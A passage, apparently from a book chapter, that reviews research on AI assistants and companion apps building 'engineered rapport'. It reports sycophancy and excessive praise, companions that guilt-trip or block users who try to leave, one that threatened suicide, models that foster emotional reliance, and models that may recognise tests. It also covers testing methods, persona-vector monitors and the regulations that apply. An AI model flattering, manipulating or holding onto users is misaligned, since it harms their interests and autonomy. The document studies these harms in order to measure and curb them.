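Onour Impram of Marmara University and Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University led a 2026 review of people's bonds with AI in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that they examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. They don't deny that people form meaningful bonds with AI. They think involvement varies widely and doesn't follow a single path from warm feelings to a clinical disorder.

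Their conclusion depends on strict definitions. In attachment theory, a person is attached to someone if they want to stay close to them, turn to them when distressed, rely on them as a secure base for exploring the world and miss them when separated. Problematic use means losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life or continuing despite harm. Chatting with an assistant every evening and enjoying it doesn't meet either definition. The table compares these criteria with what Kirk and colleagues measured.

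| Criterion | Evidence in the four-week trial |
|---|---|
| Wants to stay close | Partial: a wish to talk between sessions and to seek AI companionship later |
| Turns to it when distressed | Partial: a wish to discuss problems with it |
| Uses it as a secure base | None |
| Feels distress at separation | Some: weekly ratings of sadness, and the choice to say goodbye |
| Loses control over use | None, because the researchers scheduled the conversations |
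| Lets it crowd out other parts of life | No sign of worse social health |
| Continues despite harm | None |

The trial and the review are compatible on most of the facts. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth increased several feelings associated with attachment, which can be true even if few participants met the full definition. They also acknowledge that severe dependency involves pursuing something despite harm, and suggest that AI use is more likely to displace healthier activities.

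Kirk and colleagues and the review disagree about how to interpret weak signs. Kirk and colleagues use "attachment" for any of several feelings that warmth increased, while the review reserves the word for a bond that serves all four functions. Kirk and colleagues also see growing sadness alongside declining enjoyment as an early signal of dependency, while the review warns against assuming that such feelings lead toward a disorder. The four-week trial can't settle this, because its conversations were scheduled and nobody could overuse the model.

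Other researchers define these terms differently. *Human-AI attachment* describes scholars who want studies to follow the classic definition strictly, while noting that Replika and similar apps can evoke behavior much like human attachment. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, includes one study that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment and difficulty stopping. Another study in the review treats a feeling of "incompleteness" without access to AI as a sign of emotional attachment. Defining addiction partly as attachment makes it hard to identify people who are attached but doing well.

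Reactions to losing an AI are equally open to interpretation. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users expressed grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal but adds that they may not amount to a diagnosable condition. People also grieve when a friend moves away, and we don't consider that a sign of addiction. The woman who cried over Barry may have been dependent on him, or she may have lost something that was good for her, and we can't tell which from her tears alone.

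Not every trial finds that an AI's design affects dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which 981 people were randomly assigned to different conditions, with no significant effects on outcomes that included emotional dependence. Kirk and colleagues had twice as many participants and changed the model's warmth directly, which may be why they detected differences. Most of those differences were under 10 points on a 100-point scale, so a smaller study could easily have missed them.

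Users also bring expectations. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 people who already used AI companions talk once a week to a generic chatbot. At first they saw it differently from their own companion, but by the third week their views of the two had begun to converge. Perhaps people who are used to a companion soon treat any chatbot as one. The study had no comparison group without a companion, so it can't separate the effect of those habits from the effect of repeated conversation.

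A better test of dependency would let people use warm and cold models as much as they liked, without payment, and record what they gave up for it. If users of the warm model kept returning while enjoying it less and seeing less of their friends, the case for calling it dependency would be much stronger. If they gradually stopped using it once the novelty wore off, the sadness in the trial would look more like ordinary regret at the end of a holiday.

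## How to detect engineered rapport

Players of *Dragon Age: Inquisition* can't see a companion's approval score, but they can work out what changes it. A player can save the game before a conversation, pick one answer, note whether the companion approves, then reload and pick another. Everything else stays the same, so any difference in the reaction comes from the answer.

People can test an assistant in much the same way, even if its developer reveals nothing about how it trains the model. They give the assistant the same task repeatedly while changing one thing about the user, then compare the replies.

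### One change at a time

The task should have a correct answer that doesn't depend on who is asking. For example, a user might ask whether a café's budget is sound when an addition error in it hides a loss. In the plain version, the user just asks. In other versions, the user also praises the assistant, insists that the budget is fine, confides that they have just lost their job, or says they have to leave. To test whether payment affects the reply, the tester sends the plain version from both a free and a paid account, using the same model for both. Each attempt starts a new conversation with memory turned off. The tester repeats every version many times because an assistant's replies vary by chance.

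The effect of a change c on a measure M is the average with the change minus the average without it:

$$D_M(c) = \bar{M}_c - \bar{M}_0$$

The measures here are warmth (people's ratings of the replies from 1 to 10), agreement (the share of replies that approve the budget) and accuracy (the share that find the mistake). Goodbyes need a fourth measure, the share of replies that encourage the user to keep talking. The table gives an example with 100 replies per version, and all its numbers are invented. The measure is a simple one made up for this example, not an established test.

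| What changes | Warmth | Approves the budget | Finds the mistake | Encourages more talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | 10% | 90% | 20% |
| User praises the assistant | 6.4 | 35% | 66% | 24% |
| User insists the budget is fine | 5.1 | 30% | 71% | 22% |
| User confides a job loss | 7.8 | 12% | 89% | 26% |
| User has a paid account | 5.2 | 11% | 90% | 20% |
| User has to leave | 5.5 | 10% | 89% | 48% |

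Praise raises approval of the budget by 25 percentage points, from 10% to 35%, and lowers accuracy by 24 points. With 100 replies per version, the margin of error on the rise in approval is about 11 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2-point rise after the user confides a job loss has a margin of about 9 points, so the true effect could be anything from a 7-point fall to an 11-point rise. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take more than 800 replies per version. A real test should also use many different tasks, since an assistant may respond unusually to tasks about cafés.

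### When a change is appropriate

In this example, the largest change in warmth is harmless. Someone who has just lost a job may need kindness, and the assistant can be kind and still point out the mistake. Praise for the assistant has no bearing on whether the budget adds up, so an assistant that changes its verdict when praised is being sycophantic.

The tester therefore has to judge whether the added sentence gives a good reason for the change. Disagreement sometimes does, as when a user explains that the rent is quarterly, not monthly. That is new information, and the verdict should change if the user is right. Losing a job could also reasonably affect advice about whether a user should risk their savings on a café, though it can't affect the arithmetic.

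A user's distress can affect an assistant's accuracy as well as its tone. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They gave the warm and original versions the same factual and medical questions, sometimes adding a sentence about the user's feelings. Without that sentence, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals'. Unlike in the invented example, sadness did more damage than flattery. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model.

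Shi, Mehreen and colleagues object in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) that training a model on new conversations can make it less accurate whatever their tone. They trained three open models on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, without adding warmth, and found losses comparable to or larger than those from training on warm versions. Llama-3.1-8B's score on a math test fell from 0.39 to 0.25 after the plain training, but was 0.41 after the warm training.

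Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had tried to rule this out by training two models on cold versions of their conversations, which left accuracy about the same or better. Shi and colleagues got a different result, perhaps because they used different models and about ten times as many conversations. Their objection is a good reason to doubt that warmth caused all the extra errors on plain questions. It explains less well why users' sadness widened the gap, unless plain training also makes models more sensitive to a user's mood.

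### Pushback, opposite sides and praise

The kind of pressure matters too, and its effect differs between models. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, had two small models answer trivia questions and then challenged each answer with one of four scripted objections. One model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases, and the other in 43.1%. Qwen switched most often after a bare "Are you sure?" (49.7%, against 37.7% after an emotional appeal), while Llama switched most often after the emotional appeal (52.4%, against 37.8% after "Are you sure?"). A tester who tried only one objection could easily misjudge which model switches more often overall.

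The same objections led the models to correct a wrong answer only about 13% of the time. If the models had been reconsidering sensibly, they would have corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

Many personal questions have no answer key, but a tester can still check for consistency. In one test, Yang and colleagues had a model judge the same dispute twice, once as told by each side. If the model finds the storyteller in the right both times, it is siding with the user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) applies a similar idea to 30 decisions, with opening messages that lean each way. It measures whether the assistant offers more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and rates flattery separately. The separate rating is useful because one-sided facts can change people's minds without any compliments, as earlier experiments on political opinions found.

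Praise is harder to judge, since some of it is deserved. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, estimate how much praise a contribution warrants, given its quality and what one would expect of the person. They count only the excess:

$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\ \text{praise given} - \text{praise warranted})$$

"Great job" is a reasonable reply to a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum, but excessive for an engineer who has solved the same one. In tests with invented users, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies and 15.1% of GPT-5.4's contained excessive praise. The rates rose to 41.9% and 53.9% when users offered moral arguments, whose quality is a matter of judgment. Claude's rate on economics questions was 1.3%.

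Vennemeyer and colleagues also tried changing only one thing in the input, adding "What do you think?" to the user's message. The rate of excessive praise rose from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude and nearly doubled for Qwen3 30B, from 20.4% to 37.7%. The users' work was no better, and people who ask for an opinion probably want an honest one.

### Benchmarks for manipulation and companionship

Other tests use a fixed set of prompts, called a benchmark, and count how often each model responds badly. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts covering six manipulative patterns, including sycophancy and "user retention", defined as trying to foster a sense of friendship. On average, the models showed the pattern being tested 48% of the time. The rate was 77% for user retention and 13% for sycophancy.

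Those figures come from prompts designed to provoke the behavior. One retention prompt describes an awful day and asks the chatbot to be a friend for a while, so an ordinary kind reply could count against the model. The models tested are also old. The newest date from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests whether AI models encourage companionship. The researchers listed 31 behaviors from Reddit users' accounts of their bonds with AI, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and had language models write 368 messages that display them. They sent these messages to four models, and another model graded whether each reply encouraged companionship, for example by claiming feelings, or maintained a boundary, for example by directing the user to other people. All four encouraged companionship more than they maintained boundaries.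 Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users spoke of love or friendship. But when users described loneliness or grief, it was among the least likely to set boundaries, and set fewer than OpenAI's o3-mini. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable. But the two groups of messages also differ in topic and wording, so vulnerability may not be the cause. A test that added loneliness to an otherwise identical message could settle this.

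The most recent results come from *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 26 models released up to September 2026. The researchers took opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations and had models rewrite some to broaden the range. They kept messages that had led at least one older model to break one of nine rules, including rules against flattering users unprompted, claiming emotions and prolonging a conversation beyond what the user asked for. This produced 969 messages and 3,147 checks.

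xAI's Grok-4.7 failed the fewest checks (13.8%), followed by OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra (19.2%). Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. Grok-3 had failed 67.3%, the worst result of all, so xAI went from last place to first in 19 months, during which it also released Ani. The benchmark tests the models without a companion's instructions, and Grok-4.7's good result therefore can't be assumed to hold for her.

Huang and colleagues chose messages that older models had handled badly, so ordinary users probably encounter these behaviors less often than the rates suggest, and the rates are more useful for comparing models. Across all 26 models, flattery appeared in 54% of the relevant checks. In 63%, the model offered itself to a user in distress as a source of comfort or a replacement for human connection. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made almost no difference.

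### Saying goodbye

A goodbye is a good test because the user has plainly said they want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

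GPT-4o then played a user who exchanged four messages with a companion app and said goodbye, which produced 200 replies from each of six apps. Two people judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss or ignoring the goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

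The audit did not compare the apps' replies to goodbyes with their replies to ordinary messages, so some of the pressure it found may not be specific to goodbyes. About a fifth of the manipulative replies pressured the user by asking questions, and an app that ends every message with a question will do so after a goodbye too. On several apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some of these may be possessive by design. The user faces the same pressure whatever the cause, but the developer would need a different fix for each cause.

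De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 Americans chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The groups differed only in how the companion replied to the goodbye. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
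| Wants to say "one more thing" first | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five kinds of manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer. Anger explained some of the extra messages after each kind, and curiosity explained the effect of promising one more thing. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In 75% of 250 conversations where people wrote again, they repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. A company that measured only minutes and messages would count all of this as success.

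Unlike the friendly goodbye, though, the other replies give the user something to answer. A harmless question, such as what the user is doing tonight, might also have kept people talking for a while. Without that comparison, the experiment can't separate the effect of manipulation from the ordinary urge to answer.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI, some of which had ended permanently. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. Most used companion apps, but some had relationships with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Participants described AI partners that asked for constant reassurance, ended each message with another question and acted jealous of real boyfriends.

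When one woman tried to break up with her Character.AI partner, he threatened to kill himself. Another user had based him on a book character with a mental illness, so the model may have been playing the part faithfully. The woman knew he wasn't real, but the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship. The study had 16 participants, some of whom had already posted about their experiences, so it can't show how common the patterns are. But it covers relationships that lasted months or years, whereas the audit of farewells stopped after four exchanges.

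### Looking inside the model

A developer can also look for a trait in the model's activations. In a 2025 Anthropic paper, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose. An automated process takes a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and has the model produce replies with and without it. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

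$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

Kirk and colleagues added a vector of this general kind to a model's activations to make it warmer. To monitor a model, the developer leaves the activations h alone and measures how far they point in the vector's direction:

$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

In the café test, a jump in s after the user praised the assistant would suggest a shift toward sycophancy, possibly before the model began its reply. The developer could then check whether the reply was more agreeable.

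However, a low reading on one vector doesn't rule the trait out. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues steered two models with vectors for critical roles, such as a skeptic and a judge, that other researchers had built without data on sycophancy. On average, these vectors reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a vector built for that purpose in one model and 98% as much in the other, although their directions were almost unrelated to that vector's. Multiple directions can therefore affect how much a model agrees. In the second model, even random vectors reduced sycophancy somewhat, so part of the effect may come from simply disturbing the model.

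Aamir and Bin Adil show that a vector can easily appear to work when it is tested on the same cases it was built from. They looked for one that would predict whether the model would abandon a correct answer, before it replied. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the vector from their 52-case pilot scored 0.81 on the cases used to build it but 0.53 on questions it had not seen. Even with far more data, the best scores on unseen questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama. The same method perfectly detected whether the user had objected, so it could find a signal when there was one.

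The study covered only tiny models and one position in the text, so a larger model might well contain a usable signal. Anyone who relies on a persona vector should still test it on new conversations. Outsiders can do this only with models whose weights are public, since the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't give users access to activations.

### Who grades the replies

Most of these tests use a language model to grade thousands of replies, and the grader may have the same bias the test is meant to detect. A model that routinely calls ordinary ideas insightful may fail to mark such praise as excessive in another model's replies. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared graders with human judgments. Given one reply that people had found excessive and one they had not, GPT-5.4 scored the excessive one higher only about 70% of the time. Their own measure, which estimates separately how much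 praise is warranted, did so 92% of the time, and 84% when two experienced teachers supplied the judgments.

Kran and colleagues used three AI graders and compared their judgments with people's. On sycophancy, GPT-4o agreed with the human graders fairly well (0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but Gemini 1.5 Pro did not (0.27). Gemini was also more lenient than the other two graders when Gemini models favored Google's products. Using several graders exposes such favoritism. Huang and colleagues found that their ranking of models hardly changed when they switched to a grader from another company. This is some evidence against favoritism, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all the graders share.

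Simpler methods fail too. Aamir and Bin Adil found that searching replies for the correct answer missed many cases in which a model gave in, because a reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains "Mars". When they switched to a model as grader, their program searched its verdicts for "CORRECT", which also matched "INCORRECT". They noticed the error when a very small model got a perfect score on trivia. Reading a sample of the replies is tedious, but it catches mistakes like these.

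### What a short test misses

Rapport and some of its problems take time to develop, so a test that ends after one reply is too short to show them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines chat logs from people who exchanged up to tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The romance may not be the cause, since people who are already absorbed may both talk longer and become more romantic.

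A longer scripted conversation can reveal behavior that a chatbot's first reply doesn't show. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a simulated user discloses suicidal thoughts to 17 chatbots and turns down each suggestion to seek help. The researchers counted how many refusals it took before a chatbot stopped recommending outside help, and how often it presented itself as the user's support instead. Flagship models appeared at both ends of the range.

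A model's ranking can change when conversations run a few turns longer. Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 real conversations of two to five turns. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, which had ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages, fell to 11th and 14th, mainly because they flattered users and imitated casual human speech far more often.

A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. Six hundred near-identical messages about a café budget don't look much like normal use, and neither does a goodbye after exactly four exchanges. Realistic messages help. Huang and colleagues showed participants pairs of real and rewritten messages, and the participants picked out the real one less often than chance. But a model may still recognize a test message that people mistake for a real one, and none of these studies checked for that.

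Developers can also train on a published benchmark, which Kran and colleagues recommend to remove manipulative patterns. This may improve the model, but the benchmark then becomes a poor measure of how it behaves elsewhere. Huang and colleagues kept their longer conversations secret for this reason. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra still had the lowest failure rates on those conversations (20.1% and 24.0%), so their improvement was not limited to the public questions.

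Finally, outsiders can observe what a chatbot does but not what its company intends. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had an AI boyfriend who blocked her when they argued, and winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. The company might have designed the quarrels to sell messages, or the model might have learned them from romantic fiction. A tester could compare free accounts close to their limit with paid accounts that have no limit. If the boyfriend started more quarrels with users who were about to run out, deliberate design would look much more likely. Proving it would require the company's own records of what it measured and rewarded.

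## How to limit engineered rapport

A company can reduce engineered rapport by changing what it rewards in training and how its product treats users who stay away or want to leave. It doesn't have to determine first whether anyone intended the rapport. Game designers have tried versions of most of these changes, though usually to make characters more convincing rather than to protect players.

### Rewarding something other than agreement

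The rivalry scale in *Dragon Age II* meant players no longer had to agree with a companion, but it rewarded them for disagreeing every time. Similarly, a developer who rewarded an assistant for contradicting users would get an assistant that objects to good plans.

Rewarding consistency is safer. The developer writes each training question in two versions, one from a user who leans toward an answer and one from a user who leans against it. The assistant earns the reward only if it gives the right answer both times, so it can't earn the reward by always agreeing with the user. This works for questions with checkable answers. For other requests, such as those about cover letters or quarrels, the developer has to estimate how much of a reply's score comes from flattery and subtract that amount.

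The estimate has to be fairly accurate. In the earlier cover letter example, opening with praise raised a reply's score by 0.2, and training with β = 0.1 increased the share of replies that opened with praise from 50% to 88%. The table shows what the same formula gives after different corrections.

| Points subtracted for praise | Remaining lead | Replies with praise after training |
|---|---|---|
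| 0 | 0.20 | 88% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 73% |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 62% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.30 | −0.10 | 27% |

Subtracting too much makes the assistant stingy with praise, including praise that the letter deserves.

Naveed and Fain provide the best evidence of the downside, although they used instructions instead of training. People trusted the more accurate version of GPT-5.4-mini less than the default. If only one company makes this change, it may lose users to a more flattering competitor. The change may also not go far enough, because Yang and colleagues found that much of the sycophancy was already present in models before preference training. The developer would then have to clean up the example texts too.

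### Asking again after a month

Players of *The Witcher 3* who rated their decisions about the Bloody Baron immediately would be judging them without knowing his fate, unlike players who rated them afterward. Similarly, someone who asks an assistant about a quarrel with a friend may think the advice is excellent that evening, but the friend may still not be speaking to them three weeks later.

Kirk and colleagues' trial supports waiting to collect ratings, since the warm models' lead in engagement shrank over the month. They didn't train a model on the later ratings, so we can only infer that doing so would produce a better assistant. The question also matters. Asking people whether they would miss the assistant would reward attachment, which grew during the trial. Asking whether the advice worked out, or whether they regret the time they spent, would better reflect their interests.

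Late ratings take longer to collect and are hard to trace to a particular reply. A developer can avoid tracing them by randomly assigning users to different versions for a month and comparing ratings between versions, but this yields far less data than millions of clicks.

The developer also has to survey the people who left. Suppose that 60 of 100 users still use the assistant after a month and rate it 8 out of 10, while the 40 who quit would have rated it 3. A survey of current users would give an average of 8, but the average for all 100 would be 6.

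### A cooler default

Players of *Dragon Age: Origins* choose whom to flirt with, and they can remain just friends with Alistair if they prefer. An assistant could likewise start out polite and helpful, and become more intimate only if the user asks.

Judging by Kirk and colleagues' trial, such a default would make the assistant somewhat less enjoyable to use but no less helpful. The protection would probably be modest, since the topic of conversation affected reliance more than the model's warmth did. A developer worried about reliance might therefore do better to stop the assistant from steering conversations toward the user's private life than to make it sound less friendly.

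The other possibility is to let users decide. In *Improving the Protection of Rights in Humanlike Interaction Services* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily, Cui Jingzi argues that providers should offer separate, clear controls for the functions that most affect the emotional bond. Users could then counteract features meant to keep them coming back. OpenAI's settings for warmth and enthusiasm offer some of this control.

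Such a control respects people's preferences, but the users most attached to an assistant may be the ones who turn up the warmth. The control should change only the assistant's manner, because the café owner who picks "Friendly" still needs to hear about the addition error. Researchers disagree about whether a model can be trained to be warmer without becoming less accurate.

### Levels, streaks and endings

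A company can remove levels, streaks and daily rewards without changing the language model. Games such as *Coral Island* show that a relationship system can work without penalties for absence.

There is little evidence that removing streaks and levels would protect chatbot users. Audits by Common Sense Media and by Rauh and colleagues found these features in several products, but neither measured what happens when a company removes them. Removing them is not enough, as Nomi's pleading character showed, but it would at least end the daily routine that takes Linky's users past a subscription offer. The company would be the main loser, since users who enjoy levels could keep ones that never fall and don't unlock affection.

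Most story-driven games also end, while a companion app can continue indefinitely. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) treats this lack of a natural ending as a possible source of harm. It quotes a Replika user who felt negligent on realizing that the chatbot's existence depended on their conversations. The user stopped talking to it for about a day and wondered how it could "go on without me". Other Replika users have described guilt and shame about deleting an account or leaving it idle.

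Giving the character a limited lifespan could make matters worse, since children were upset when their neglected Tamagotchis died. Knox and colleagues point to a gentler version, in which some well-raised Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and moved away. Their owners had no reason to feel guilty about losing them.

Knox and colleagues present their causal claims as hypotheses for others to test, and a happy departure may not console a person who has talked to a companion for two years. A company that charges by the month would also be hard to persuade to offer one. The equivalent for an assistant is much simpler. When it has finished a task, such as fixing a spreadsheet, it can stop without adding a question to keep the user there.

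### Leaving without an argument

A player can save and close *Stardew Valley* without persuading Linus to let them go, and he greets them the same way whenever they return.

Companion apps could easily let users leave when they say goodbye, as the wellness app Flourish did in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues. This would somewhat reduce the time people spend in the app, but many people spend that extra time repeating that they want to leave.

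Limits on engineered rapport need to cover the interface as well as the character. Rauh and colleagues found that whenever a user closed a chat in HiWaifu, a pop-up suggested similar characters. A developer could train the characters to handle goodbyes well and still leave that pop-up in place.

A chatbot should answer a goodbye with more than a farewell only when the user is in danger, however sad its character claims to be. A user who says goodbye after talking about suicide, for example, needs help, and a chatbot that merely wished them a peaceful night would fail them.

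### Showing or hiding the score

Showing people the score may not make them safer. The approval bar in *Dragon Age: Origins* made the system plain, but it also gave players something to aim for, and they learned to say whatever raised it. A user who sees Ani's meter rise after a flirtatious remark has the same reason to make another one, and a company that charges for access has a reason to want the user to continue.

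Hiding the score doesn't protect people either, since players of *Inquisition* could still pander without the bar. Hiding it may make a character feel more like a person. That is an achievement in a story, but in a companion app it removes the clearest warning that a program is calculating the affection. Users of assistants already lack that warning, and many of Cheng's participants thought flattering models were objective.

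Disclosure would be more useful if it covered what the developer rewards, such as thumbs-up clicks or long conversations, but it still might not help ordinary users much. An AI label did not protect Cheng's participants from flattery, though the researchers didn't test a more specific warning, such as a notice that the developer had trained the model to please. The information could be more useful to outside testers, who would then know where to look.

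The more promising lesson from *Inquisition* is to make less depend on approval, so users gain little by pandering, whether or not they can see the score.

### What developers ask of their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Under the late 2025 editions of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, the assistant should not flatter users or always agree with them, and it should keep the facts in an answer the same however the user phrases the question. Testers can check the second rule by changing one detail about the user and seeing whether the facts in the answer change. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on supporting users' ties to other people and avoiding behavior that encourages isolation or emotional reliance.

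Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude also rules out flattery and any attempt to build engagement or reliance that doesn't serve the person. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as getting code written without learning to write it. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares whether they have other support.

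Both companies' models still fell short of the aims in these documents when Huang and colleagues tested them. A company can also instruct its model to behave in the way that OpenAI and Anthropic say they want to avoid, as the leaked prompt for Ani shows.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

China has gone furthest in turning such aims into law. Five government agencies published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services in April 2026, and the rules took effect on July 15. They cover services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of communicating. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

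The table sets out the provisions that bear on engineered rapport, beside those of California and New York.

| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Providers may not induce it or make it a goal of the service | No provision | No provision |
| Emotional manipulation | Providers may not use it to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights | No provision | No provision |
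| Reminders during long use | Every two hours | Every three hours, for users the operator knows are minors | Every three hours |
| Leaving | The service must stop promptly when the user asks, and may not obstruct them by continuing to interact | No provision | No provision |

The Chinese ban on dependence may be narrower than it looks. The clause in Article 8 names excessive catering to users, inducing dependence or addiction, and damage to their real relationships. In City-Yuwa Partners' Japanese translation of the Measures (2026), the catering induces the dependence, which then damages the relationships. On that reading, flattery alone doesn't break the rule, and a regulator has to show that a user's real relationships suffered.

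Article 10 bars a company from making it a goal of its service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. A regulator enforcing this would have good reason to ask what the company measures and rewards, which outside testers can't see.

The reminders are easier to enforce but probably less useful. The two-hour reminder applies to any continuous use in both the full translation and Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), though Latham & Watkins connect it to users who show signs of dependence. Some participants in Kirk's trial became attached to their model while talking to it for five to ten minutes a day, so they would never have seen this reminder. Users with signs of dependence must also get a pop-up stating that an AI generated the content. Liu Xiaochun, a law scholar whom Xinhua quotes, suggests the wording "This is a machine,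 not a real person". Players of *Dragon Age* fall for Alistair even though they know he isn't a real person.

The rule on leaving covers a specific act and would seem to prohibit most of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested. But Article 19 refers to users who ask to exit through a window, a voice command or a keyword, so it might not apply to the researcher who told Nomi's character in conversation that they planned to delete the app.

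Another article requires providers to step in when a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. A chatbot therefore has to let most users leave immediately while still recognizing the few it should try to help.

### Companies that withdrew instead

Several large companies responded by closing services before the rules took effect. ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, and Alibaba's, Qwen, had let users build characters with fixed personalities. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that both companies were withdrawing them. Alibaba planned to disable Qwen's humanlike and user-made characters on July 10, and ByteDance set July 15 for Doubao, according to a fuller copy of the article published by ChinaTechNews.com (2026). Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its assistant, Yuanbao,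 in June.

The fines can hardly explain this. The largest fine under the Measures is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a company to stop a service, which is a more serious threat.

In Song and Wen's *New Rules on Humanlike AI Take Effect* (2026), Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, says companies may close features because compliance is costly and the term "emotional interaction" is vague. People understand emotion differently, so he asks how far a conversation has to go before it counts as emotional interaction. Companies that can't tell would rather close a feature than risk breaking the rules. He also expects private, one-to-one conversations to be especially difficult to supervise.

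Before the rules were finalized, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) warned that their effect would depend heavily on whether they covered only companions or nearly all chatbots. The exemptions narrowed the scope but did not remove the problem. In *From "Functional Drift" to "Cost Pressure"*, Zhang (2026) points out that general assistants such as ChatGPT can also produce emotional dependence, and doubts that a distinction between types of service will hold. For example, someone may open a work assistant for help with a spreadsheet and end up talking to it about a divorce.

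Reports from July and August describe companies closing or changing services but mention no fines by regulators, so it is too early to know how the authorities will interpret the ban on catering to users.

### Companion laws in California and New York

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026, and is mostly about suicide, minors and disclosure. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. An early version of the bill also targeted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which resemble Linky's random draws, but legislators dropped that clause.

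The definition of a companion is broader than China's in one respect. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, even if the company didn't set out to provide this. An assistant such as ChatGPT could qualify, since the exemption for productivity and customer service covers only bots that do nothing else.

Video games get their own exemption, provided the character discusses only the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. Alistair doesn't need the exemption, because he has no artificial intelligence that adapts to what players type. The characters in *Where Winds Meet* might need it, though Zhao Dali arguably strayed from the game by discussing what to cook with potatoes and ketchup.

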